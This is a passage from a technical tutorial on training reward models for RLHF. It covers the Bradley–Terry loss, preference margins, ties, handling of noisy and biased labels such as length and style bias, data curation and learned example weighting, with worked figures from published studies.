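4. It averages the losses over all the pairs in the batch.
5. It takes a gradient step, which tends to raise the preferred response's score and lower the other one.

### Deriving the loss

The loss follows from an assumption about how people choose. In Bradley and Terry's model, which dates from 1952, each option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, and their strengths are the exponentials of those scores, then

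P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of one such factor per pair. Training looks for the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of pairs N gives the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(gᵢ)

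where gᵢ is the reward gap of pair i.

Only the difference between scores matters, because adding a constant c to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every strength by exp(c), which cancels in the choice probability. The constant can even differ between prompts, because each pair compares responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of code therefore doesn't show that the poem is better. Since the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, OpenAI set it separately when training InstructGPT, an early assistant model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the scores were shifted so that human-written answers averaged zero before reinforcement learning began.

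Multiplying the scores changes the loss because it changes the gap between the two responses' scores. Doubling the scores turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted share of people who prefer the first response from 73% to 88%. If 73% of the annotators prefer it, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of about 1. With only one label per pair, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap, just as growing margins kept lowering the classification loss when example weights lost their effect.

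### Which pairs dominate the update

The gradient of the loss on one pair with gap g is

−σ(−g) · [∇r(preferred) − ∇r(rejected)]

The factor σ(−g) is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong choice, and it automatically weights each example.

| Reward gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Weight σ(−g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
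| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 points has eight times the weight of a pair that it ranks correctly by 2. If a batch contains 90 pairs with a gap of 2 and 10 with a gap of −3, the 10 wrongly ranked pairs hold 47% of the total weight. Like other rules that favour high losses, this helps only when the labels are right.

The weight can't exceed 1, so a pair with a gap of −10 counts only slightly more than one with a gap of −3. If two responses are nearly identical, their gradients in the formula's bracket almost cancel, so the pair has little influence whatever its weight.

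### Several responses to one prompt

To speed up data collection, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36.

OpenAI first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can use it in eight separate updates. The model tended to overfit after one pass even without this repetition. The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 independent comparisons would, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28.

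Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element stopped the overfitting, because each response then contributes to only one update per pass. Accuracy and loss on validation data both improved greatly. Training also took less compute, because the model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. Processing the pairs separately would require 72 scorings.

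The loss for a prompt is the average loss over its pairs. Without averaging, as Lambert points out, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total because they generate more pairs. A prompt with nine responses has 36 pairs and a prompt with four has 6, so in a batch with one of each, the nine-response prompt would have 86% of the weight instead of half.

This is the earlier choice between tokens, responses and prompts, with pairs as the smallest unit. Giving longer rankings more weight is also defensible, since a ranking of nine responses contains more information than a ranking of four, though not six times as much, as the number of pairs would imply. Dividing by the number of pairs also doesn't prevent overfitting. If every prompt had nine responses, dividing by 36 would only rescale the loss, and scattering each prompt's pairs over many batches would still cause overfitting.

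Meta later used a smaller version of the same grouping. Its annotators sometimes edited the preferred response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put the prompt and all its responses in one training row, in random order, which made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

### Using the strength of a preference

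Annotators often record how much better the preferred response is. The plain loss ignores this, so "much better" and "slightly better" count alike. There are two simple ways to include a strength m, such as 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

Margin loss: −log σ(g − m)

Scaled loss: −m · log σ(g)

The table gives the weight on a "much better" pair, with m = 3.

| Reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
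|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

For a pair with a preference strength of 3, the margin loss delays the point at which the pair's gradient becomes small, so the model keeps widening the score gap until it is well past 3. The scaled loss triples the plain loss's gradient at every gap, so the gradient shrinks at the same rate as in the plain loss. The margin loss therefore requires preference strengths in the same units as the scores, while the scaled loss only requires a judgment of how much each pair should count.

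In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried two sizes of margin in its reward model for helpfulness. Both improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger one helped more, but the margins pushed the scores towards two extremes. *UltraFeedback* (2023) based its margins on differences between ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 because the datasets' different rating scales could make training unstable. It set the margins to zero for datasets that contained only rankings.

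*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that margins brought only a minor gain on strongly preferred pairs, whose differences were already large. Combining margins with soft labels worked better. A soft label sets the target probability for the preferred response to a value such as 0.9 instead of 1, which stops the model from widening the score gap without limit. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink as preference data grew.

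*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) obtains margins without asking annotators for a number. Its data records which of two preferences is stronger, and the reward model's current score gap on the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair. The program has to treat that margin as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair, which would make the margin negative.

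*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the margin from the reward model itself, which keeps its ability to generate text. The margin measures how much more likely the model is to generate the preferred response than the rejected one. On role-playing dialogues, the 7-billion-parameter ChARM model ranked responses 13% better than a plain Bradley–Terry model. The full method also adds and rewrites training data, so the margin may not explain all of the improvement. The margin also biases training towards the model's existing preferences. If the model is more likely to generate the rejected response, the margin is negative, and a margin of −1 reduces the weight of a pair with equal reward scores from 0.50 to 0.27. This protects against wrong labels, but it also weakens correct labels that conflict with the model's preferences.

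### Ratings and comparisons on the same data

Another way to record the strength of a preference is to rate each response separately. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating by minimising (r − rating)², where r is the model's score. The scores then have a fixed meaning, such as 4 for perfectly helpful and 0 for not helpful, and two responses can have the same target.

Comparing this approach with Bradley–Terry training is difficult because most datasets contain only ratings or only comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same prompts and responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss, using 6,766 pairs for the comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score a better response above a worse one. The table shows overall accuracy,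 averaged over four categories.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | – |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression and the scaled loss performed about equally well, and the best result came from training a model first to predict helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. Training the regression model with the plain or margin loss instead didn't improve it. Wang and colleagues raised the best score to 94.1% by multiplying the second stage's change in parameters by 1.52.

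The differences are small. With 2,985 tasks and an accuracy of 92%, sampling error alone is about half a point, and somewhat more for an average of four categories of different sizes. The 0.3-point difference between regression and the scaled loss is within that error, while the scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the plain one is probably real. The plain and margin losses have equal totals, but the margin model was 4.1 points better on safety and 3.1 points worse on mathematics and code.

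Ratings and direct comparisons contain different information, so it makes sense to combine them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons derived from differences in ratings lose these distinctions, and in Wang and colleagues' early experiments they were a poor substitute for direct comparisons.

The choice of loss made no visible difference to policies trained directly on the pairs. The plain, margin and scaled versions of direct preference optimisation scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and each score was uncertain by about three points.

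Practitioners can also use a regression model to filter training data by keeping every response that scores above a fixed threshold. That doesn't work with a Bradley–Terry model because its scores have no fixed range. Scores from the best Bradley–Terry model in this comparison ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

### Ties and near-ties

Bradley–Terry gives each of two responses some chance of winning but has no third outcome for a tie. A tie could still enter the loss as half a win for each side:

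−½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

This loss is lowest at g = 0, and its derivative is σ(g) − ½, so training moves any gap towards zero. At a gap of 2, the derivative is 0.38, about three times the weight of a correctly ranked pair with the same gap.

Developers often remove ties instead. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators rate two responses as equally good, because they wanted them to look for small differences. For each pair, they then averaged the three most similar judgments. They dropped the 22% of pairs whose average was about zero and another 10% whose three judgments were still far apart. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Much of that rise is automatic, because they discarded the judgments and pairs with the most disagreement. Meta filtered out pairs of similar responses for Llama 3, and *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) also excludes equal and nearly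 equal pairs, on the grounds that they introduce ambiguity.

The drawback of training without ties is that the model gets no direct evidence that some differences don't matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly reward models favour one response when most annotators had called the pair a tie. On these pairs, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.79 on pairs with a clear preference. A model that recognised ties would give 0.50. Training on every annotator's label separately lowered both figures, to 0.58 and 0.67, but also brought them closer together.

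A policy trained with such scores gets a reward for differences that people don't care about. If annotators have recorded ties they agree on, keeping some of them in the data, with the half-and-half loss, is a reasonable precaution. Pairs on which people hold strong but opposite preferences need different treatment, even though their votes may also average to zero.

### Curating tens of millions of pairs

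The performance of recent open reward models comes more from their data than from new losses. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss, including focal and hinge losses, but its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses only the plain Bradley–Terry loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

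In the first of two stages, human annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and other language models. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For every pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved eight similar pairs to label next. For every pair it ranked correctly, they retrieved 8 · σ(−g), rounded up, which is three pairs when the gap g is 1 and one when it is 2. The factor σ(−g) is also what sets a pair's weight in the gradient. This stage produced about a million pairs.

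The second stage needed no human work. Liu and colleagues kept pairs whose labels agreed with the best reward model so far and used language models to judge the rest. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided a second filter.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Another version, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 88.6%.

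These gains depended on curation, not only on the number of pairs. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best model. In a separate test of one round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while filtering by humans added 2.3. Human filtering added only 0.4 points when annotators saw just the conversation and the two responses, but 3.2 when they had guidelines and research tools.

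Liu and colleagues also compared existing reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every model with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original, which used the plain loss. They limit this conclusion to that family of models, and it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that the scaled loss did better in their comparison. Wang and colleagues used 6,766 pairs with carefully collected labels for strength of preference, which pairs from 40 unrelated sources are unlikely to have. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which continues their line of datasets, still uses the scaled loss for its 70-billion-parameter models. The plain loss is a sensible default for mixed data, but the scaled loss is worth trying when annotators have recorded strength on one consistent scale.

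### What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs it didn't see in training, meaning the share in which it gives the preferred response the higher reward. This shows whether the model has learned the annotators' choices. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject the model, but high accuracy is weaker evidence in its favor.

Disagreement between people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they chose independently, even a perfect model would match a single labeller's choices only 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and the higher one if every pair is equally contentious. A validation accuracy of 95% on such data would suggest that test data had leaked into training.

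Ranking accuracy counts a score gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 as equally correct, but the size of the gap affects the later policy update. Policy search also selects the highest-scoring of many responses, so a single bad response with a very high score can do more damage than many small mistakes. If a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, the best of eight responses will outscore all seven others only 48% of the time.

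Benchmark results show the same problem. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably bring better results elsewhere. Their smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2% on RewardBench, while an older 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3%. But on a test of picking the best of several responses, the smaller model scored 68.8% and the older one 61.5%. RM-Bench varies the style of the two responses to test whether the model judges their content. In its hardest condition, the older model was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The combined regression and scaled model from Wang and colleagues, which led RewardBench in October 2024, was right 48% of the time.

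Held-out pairs usually come from the same models as the training pairs, but the policy goes on to produce responses that are in neither set. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accounted for this by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model, though most of the comparisons still came from the earlier supervised models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) is more direct in its theory, which measures a reward model by the performance of the policy that maximises its scores.

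Even that standard depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train the same starting model, which scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, with two algorithms. PPO raised the score to 58.6, and REINFORCE, a simpler method that compared each response with three others to the same prompt, raised it to 85.0. A language model judged these responses, so the exact figures may reflect its biases, but both runs used the same reward model, with the same held-out accuracy.

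## Dealing with wrong labels and misleading patterns in preference data

An annotator who clicks the wrong button and an annotator who habitually picks the longer response both produce wrong labels. The first error is random, because it is equally likely whatever the responses contain. The second is systematic, because it depends on a feature that a reward model can detect in the text. Random errors tend to cancel over many comparisons, while systematic errors form a pattern that the model learns along with the real preferences. (If two people disagree because their tastes differ, neither label is wrong, and that case needs different treatment.)

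### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose many annotators label the same comparison. All of them prefer response A, but 10% of the labels flip at random. The average Bradley–Terry loss at a reward gap of g is then

−0.9 log σ(g) − 0.1 log σ(−g)

When one label in ten is flipped, the average loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.9, which gives a gap g of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. There, each correct label has a gradient weight of 0.1 and each flipped label has a weight of 0.9, so one wrong label balances nine right ones and the gap stops growing. Without the errors, the gap would keep growing.

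More generally, if a share p of careful annotators prefers A and a share ε of all labels flips, the share of labels in favour of A is

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

When a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, but the majority choice stays the same as long as ε is below 50%. The table shows the best gap after these flips.

| Best gap without errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
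|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Random label errors shrink large score gaps the most. With 40% of labels flipped, a strong preference and an overwhelming one get almost the same gap, so the scores still rank the responses correctly but are a poor measure of how much better one is.

These figures assume many labels per comparison. Most datasets have only one, so errors can cancel only across similar pairs, and a model trained for long enough can memorise the wrong labels.

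The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some random error, mostly between responses with similar scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how this noise affects the policy that a reward model produces in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to score 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on the labels.

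In their formula, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. The formula fitted the measurements closely, and they report that it also held with noisy labels. In their theory, noise changes the constant in front of the guaranteed gain but not how the gain grows with data. The growth is slow with or without noise. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about a quarter.

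The simulation doesn't test the effect of systematic errors, because the same large model supplied the labels and measured success. If that model favoured long responses, the simulation would have counted this bias as the true preference.

### Systematic errors survive averaging

A preference for longer responses is the best-documented pattern in preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements by Singhal and colleagues, in which the longer response was preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. Newer data looks similar. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports that users preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers.

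These percentages are not error rates, since a longer answer can be better because it contains more. The problem arises when the shorter answer is better. Suppose 55% of annotators would prefer the short answer if they judged carefully, but a fifth of them vote for the long one because it looks more thorough, and nobody switches the other way. The short answer then gets 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% of the votes and loses, and collecting more votes would only make that estimate more precise. If a fifth of the votes on each side had flipped at random instead, the short answer would have won with 53%.

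According to measurements that Wang and colleagues cite, reward models also turn a mild preference for longer responses in the data into a strong correlation between length and score. One plausible reason is that a model can compare lengths in nearly every pair, while the facts that make an answer right or wrong differ from prompt to prompt. A model that always chose the longer response would match the preference label about 60% of the time.

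RM-Bench, the style-varying benchmark mentioned earlier, measures this effect. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy split, the same style in the normal split, and the less elaborate style in the hard split. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three.

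Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open model, on a public preference dataset. Its accuracy was 87.6% on the easy split, 70.6% on the normal split and 42.4% on the hard split. On mathematics, the figures were 88.7%, 60.6% and 21.4%. In the hard split, where the wrong solution looked more elaborate than the correct one, the model gave the wrong solution the higher score on almost four out of five mathematics comparisons.

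A practitioner can look for patterns in labeling errors by asking careful annotators to relabel a random sample. If the original labels are wrong more often when the better response is shorter than when it is longer, the errors are systematic. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 pairs of each kind and error rates around 20%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

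### Three corrections for random errors

The simplest correction is label smoothing, which uses the soft labels described earlier with a target of 1 − ε, where ε is the suspected error rate:

−(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g)

Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' scores is ln((1 − ε)/ε), which limits how firmly the model can memorise a wrong label. Smoothing doesn't undo the errors, though. If 10% of the repeated labels on a comparison are already wrong, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target probability from 0.90 to 0.82 and the gap that minimises the loss from 2.2 to 1.5.

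A second method does undo the errors on average, provided that the flip rate is known. If ℓ(g) is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(g) − ε ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

For a gap of 2 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss on a correct label is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.123 on a correct label and 2.377 on a flipped one. With nine correct labels for every flipped one, the corrected loss also averages 0.127.

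Because of the subtraction, the corrected loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so a flexible model with one label per pair can keep reducing it by widening every gap. Dividing by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, also magnifies random variation, by a factor of 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at a flip rate of 40%.

The third method doesn't require the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) always equals the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(g)), where K is 1. With a share ε of the labels flipped, the average loss becomes

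(1 − ε) ℓ(g) + ε [K − ℓ(g)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(g) + εK

Flipped labels multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the same scores minimise it at any flip rate below 50%.

The sigmoid loss is one of the bounded losses discussed earlier. Its gradient weight is σ(g)σ(−g), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.05 at a gap of −3, where the Bradley–Terry weight is 0.95. A pair whose label strongly contradicts the model's ranking therefore has little influence, even if the label is correct.

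Symmetric losses also discard information about how strong a preference is. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best gap between two responses' scores depends on the share of people who prefer one to the other. But the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, keeps falling as the gap grows, whether that share is 73% or 95%. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, ranking all responses correctly is enough for the trained policy to beat its starting point. This guarantee is modest because the policy update also depends on the size of the gaps.

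All three methods assume the flip rate is the same for every pair. Nishimori and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting the rate depend on which of two positions holds the better response. They argue that shuffling the positions makes these one-sided errors equivalent to symmetric ones, because swapping two responses also swaps the label. In their example, the response in the first position is better 80% of the time and those labels are always right, while half of the remaining labels are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

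However, that average can hide a pattern in the errors. Their example of one-sided error is an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. If GPT-4's answer always came first, the 10% would consist entirely of cases in which GPT-4 should have lost. Even if the positions were shuffled, a reward model that recognises GPT-4's style could still learn to reward it. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real error rates can vary from pair to pair, for instance because similar responses are harder to tell apart. None of these corrections should therefore be expected to remove a length bias.

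### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first compared the losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where a higher digit had a higher true reward. They flipped between 0% and 40% of the labels and trained a small image network for 100 passes over the data. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
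|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

The last three losses are symmetric. The ramp loss falls in a straight line between two flat sections. The unhinged loss, 1 − g, falls in a straight line without end. Its poor accuracy on unflipped labels shows that symmetry is not enough for a loss to work well. Accuracy with the logistic loss dropped nine points with only 10% of the labels flipped, even though the correct order survives in theory. The model probably memorised the flipped labels, since each pair had only one label and training made 100 passes.

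They then used direct preference optimisation to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's responses to reference responses.

| Loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Unbiased correction | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
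| Logistic and sigmoid combined | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

Label smoothing and the unbiased correction did no better than the plain loss, even though the unbiased correction was given the exact flip rate, which a practitioner would never know. The sigmoid loss was best at every noise level. It was three points ahead before any labels were flipped, so only part of its lead with 40% of labels flipped comes from resisting the added errors. The original labels may also contain errors, which would favour it too. Results were similar but closer on a second dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, where the plain loss fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid loss from 85.8% to 82.1%.

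At a flip rate of 40%, the model trained with the plain loss also lost only about five points here, compared with more than 30 on the digits. The tasks and measures differ, but a single pass through the data gives a model little chance to memorise wrong labels. In single-pass training, random errors are a moderate problem, and the sigmoid loss is the best-supported correction. The ten repetitions resampled the responses but did not retrain the model, so they understate the uncertainty.

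### Learning weights from a trusted set

When errors follow a pattern, the training labels alone can't reveal which choices are wrong. Some outside evidence has to define a good choice. Driss and colleagues use a small, carefully checked set of comparisons, which they call the target set. They look for example weights that make a reward model do well on it after training:

minimise over w: L′(θ(w))

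Here θ(w) stands for the parameters that result from training with weights w, and L′ is the loss on the trusted set. One training step shows how the weights can be adjusted by gradient descent. With a learning rate of η, the step and the resulting derivative are

θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

∂L′/∂wᵢ = −η ∇L′(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

If a training pair's gradient points in the same direction as the trusted set's gradient, the derivative of the trusted loss with respect to that pair's weight is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the pair should get less weight.

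A pair's effect also depends on what happens later in training, so Driss and colleagues apply the chain rule back through many steps. They start with all weights equal to 1 and train for a segment of the run, usually 5–10% of it. They then compute the derivative for every pair, adjust the weights, set any negative ones to zero, and continue with the next segment. After several complete runs, they use the weights in a final training run. Using only single steps, as some earlier methods did, made the results significantly worse.

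The main test used the Arena comparisons as training data and 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding as the trusted set, with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks. On a held-out set of the same size and kind, a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model had a loss of 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned ones. Giving each response a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for this domain. The learned weights raised the typical probability given to the right choice from 0.52 to 0.57. Better-judged confidence can lower the loss even when rankings don't improve, so accuracy may have improved by less than the loss suggests.

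Weighting data worked better than removing it. Driss and colleagues compared their weights with three methods that estimate each pair's influence on the trusted loss and keep only the best pairs. Weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best selection method reached 0.619 by keeping 90% of the data. When the three methods kept only 10%, their losses were between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. In one of these selections, the preferred response was the shorter one in 80.6% of pairs, so the method may have replaced one length bias with the opposite one.

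Trusted pairs can be used to tune the weights or as ordinary training data, so a practitioner has to decide how to divide them. In a test with 33,000 Arena comparisons, tuning the weights on 250 trusted pairs and training on the rest gave the lowest held-out loss at every budget, beating both training on all the trusted pairs and reserving all of them for tuning.

Driss and colleagues then tested two common sources of bad labels, using a trusted set of 3,000 expert-level comparisons. The first was 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or malicious users. Adding them to the human votes could make an unweighted model worse, particularly when there were few human votes to dilute them. Learned weights restored performance in almost every case, and the weights on the bot votes fell although nothing in the procedure identified them as bots.

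The second source was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model whose labels matched the human label 68% of the time. When all comparisons had equal weight, training on 45,000 human-labelled comparisons alone gave a better reward model than adding 110,000 Gemini-labelled ones. With learned weights, the combined data gave the best reward model. Cheap labels can therefore help when their weight varies from pair to pair, even if treating them as equal to human labels does harm.

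### Reusing the weights and changing the target

A separate weight for every pair is of no use when new data arrives. Driss and colleagues therefore also trained a rule that computes the weight from the text. An existing model converts the prompt and the two responses into 4,608 numbers, φ, and the weight is

w = log(1 + exp(a·φ + b))

which is always positive. The rule has only 4,609 adjustable values, a and b, and did about as well as separate weights. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without any further tuning. The rule learned on 45,000 human comparisons still helped when applied to all 155,577. All these models trained for a single pass over the data, which leaves little time for the weights to lose their effect in the way described earlier.

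The trusted measure need not be the Bradley–Terry loss. Arena ranks language models by their users' votes, and a reward model can produce its own ranking by averaging its scores for each model's responses. An ordinary rank jumps whenever two models change places, so it has no useful gradient. Driss and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version:

rankᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ σ((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

where uᵢ is the average score of model i, the sum covers the other models, and τ is a small constant. Every model clearly above i adds almost 1, and every model clearly below it adds almost 0.

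With equal weights, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 for language models outside the tuning data. Tuning the weights for Bradley–Terry loss raised it to 0.57, and tuning them for the smooth ranking raised it to 0.63. Training the reward model directly on the smooth ranking gave 0.33. A ranking of whole models seems to contain too little information to train a reward model, but enough to choose between reward models trained on individual comparisons. The three weightings came in the same order across nine other ways of holding out models, with median correlations of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95.

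Everyone on the team is affiliated with Hiddenweights or Arena. Arena collected the human votes, flagged the bots and publishes the ranking used as a target. Both companies have an interest in the results, which would be more convincing if an independent group replicated them on other data.

### Weights that counter a style bias

Wang and colleagues set out to reduce the style bias they had measured on RM-Bench. Their method, patterning, gives each of 74,508 training pairs its own weight in five steps:

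1. Train a reward model with equal weights.
2. Nudge its parameters at random while keeping the training loss low, and record 400 of the resulting versions.
3. For each version, measure the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split, and calculate how they vary together.
4. Choose a desired change in the benchmark losses and solve for the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
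5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The third step yields the susceptibilities, which estimate how a benchmark loss would respond if one pair counted for more. If φ is the loss on a split, ℓ the loss on the pair and L the average training loss, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose that versions with a low loss on a certain pair also tend to have a low loss on the hard split. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, so more weight on that pair should lower the hard-split loss. The weights come from

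ρ = 1 + α χ⁺ dμ

where dμ is the desired change, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities (the calculation that finds the smallest solution), and α sets the strength. The main target was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on the easy split and a lower one on the normal and hard splits. Raising the easy-split loss sounds perverse, but a model that stops relying on style has to give up the accuracy that style was providing.

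About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the absolute value of the weight, a step they describe as a heuristic. The method can therefore reverse a human label as well as give it less weight.

The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. The second version of the method sets separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

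| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose 14.2 points on the hard split and fell 14.0 points on the easy one. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the reward model made about as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them depended on style. The slight drop on the normal split confirms that it didn't get better at judging content. The change could still be worthwhile, because a policy trained to get high scores will exploit a consistent preference for long answers more easily than scattered mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

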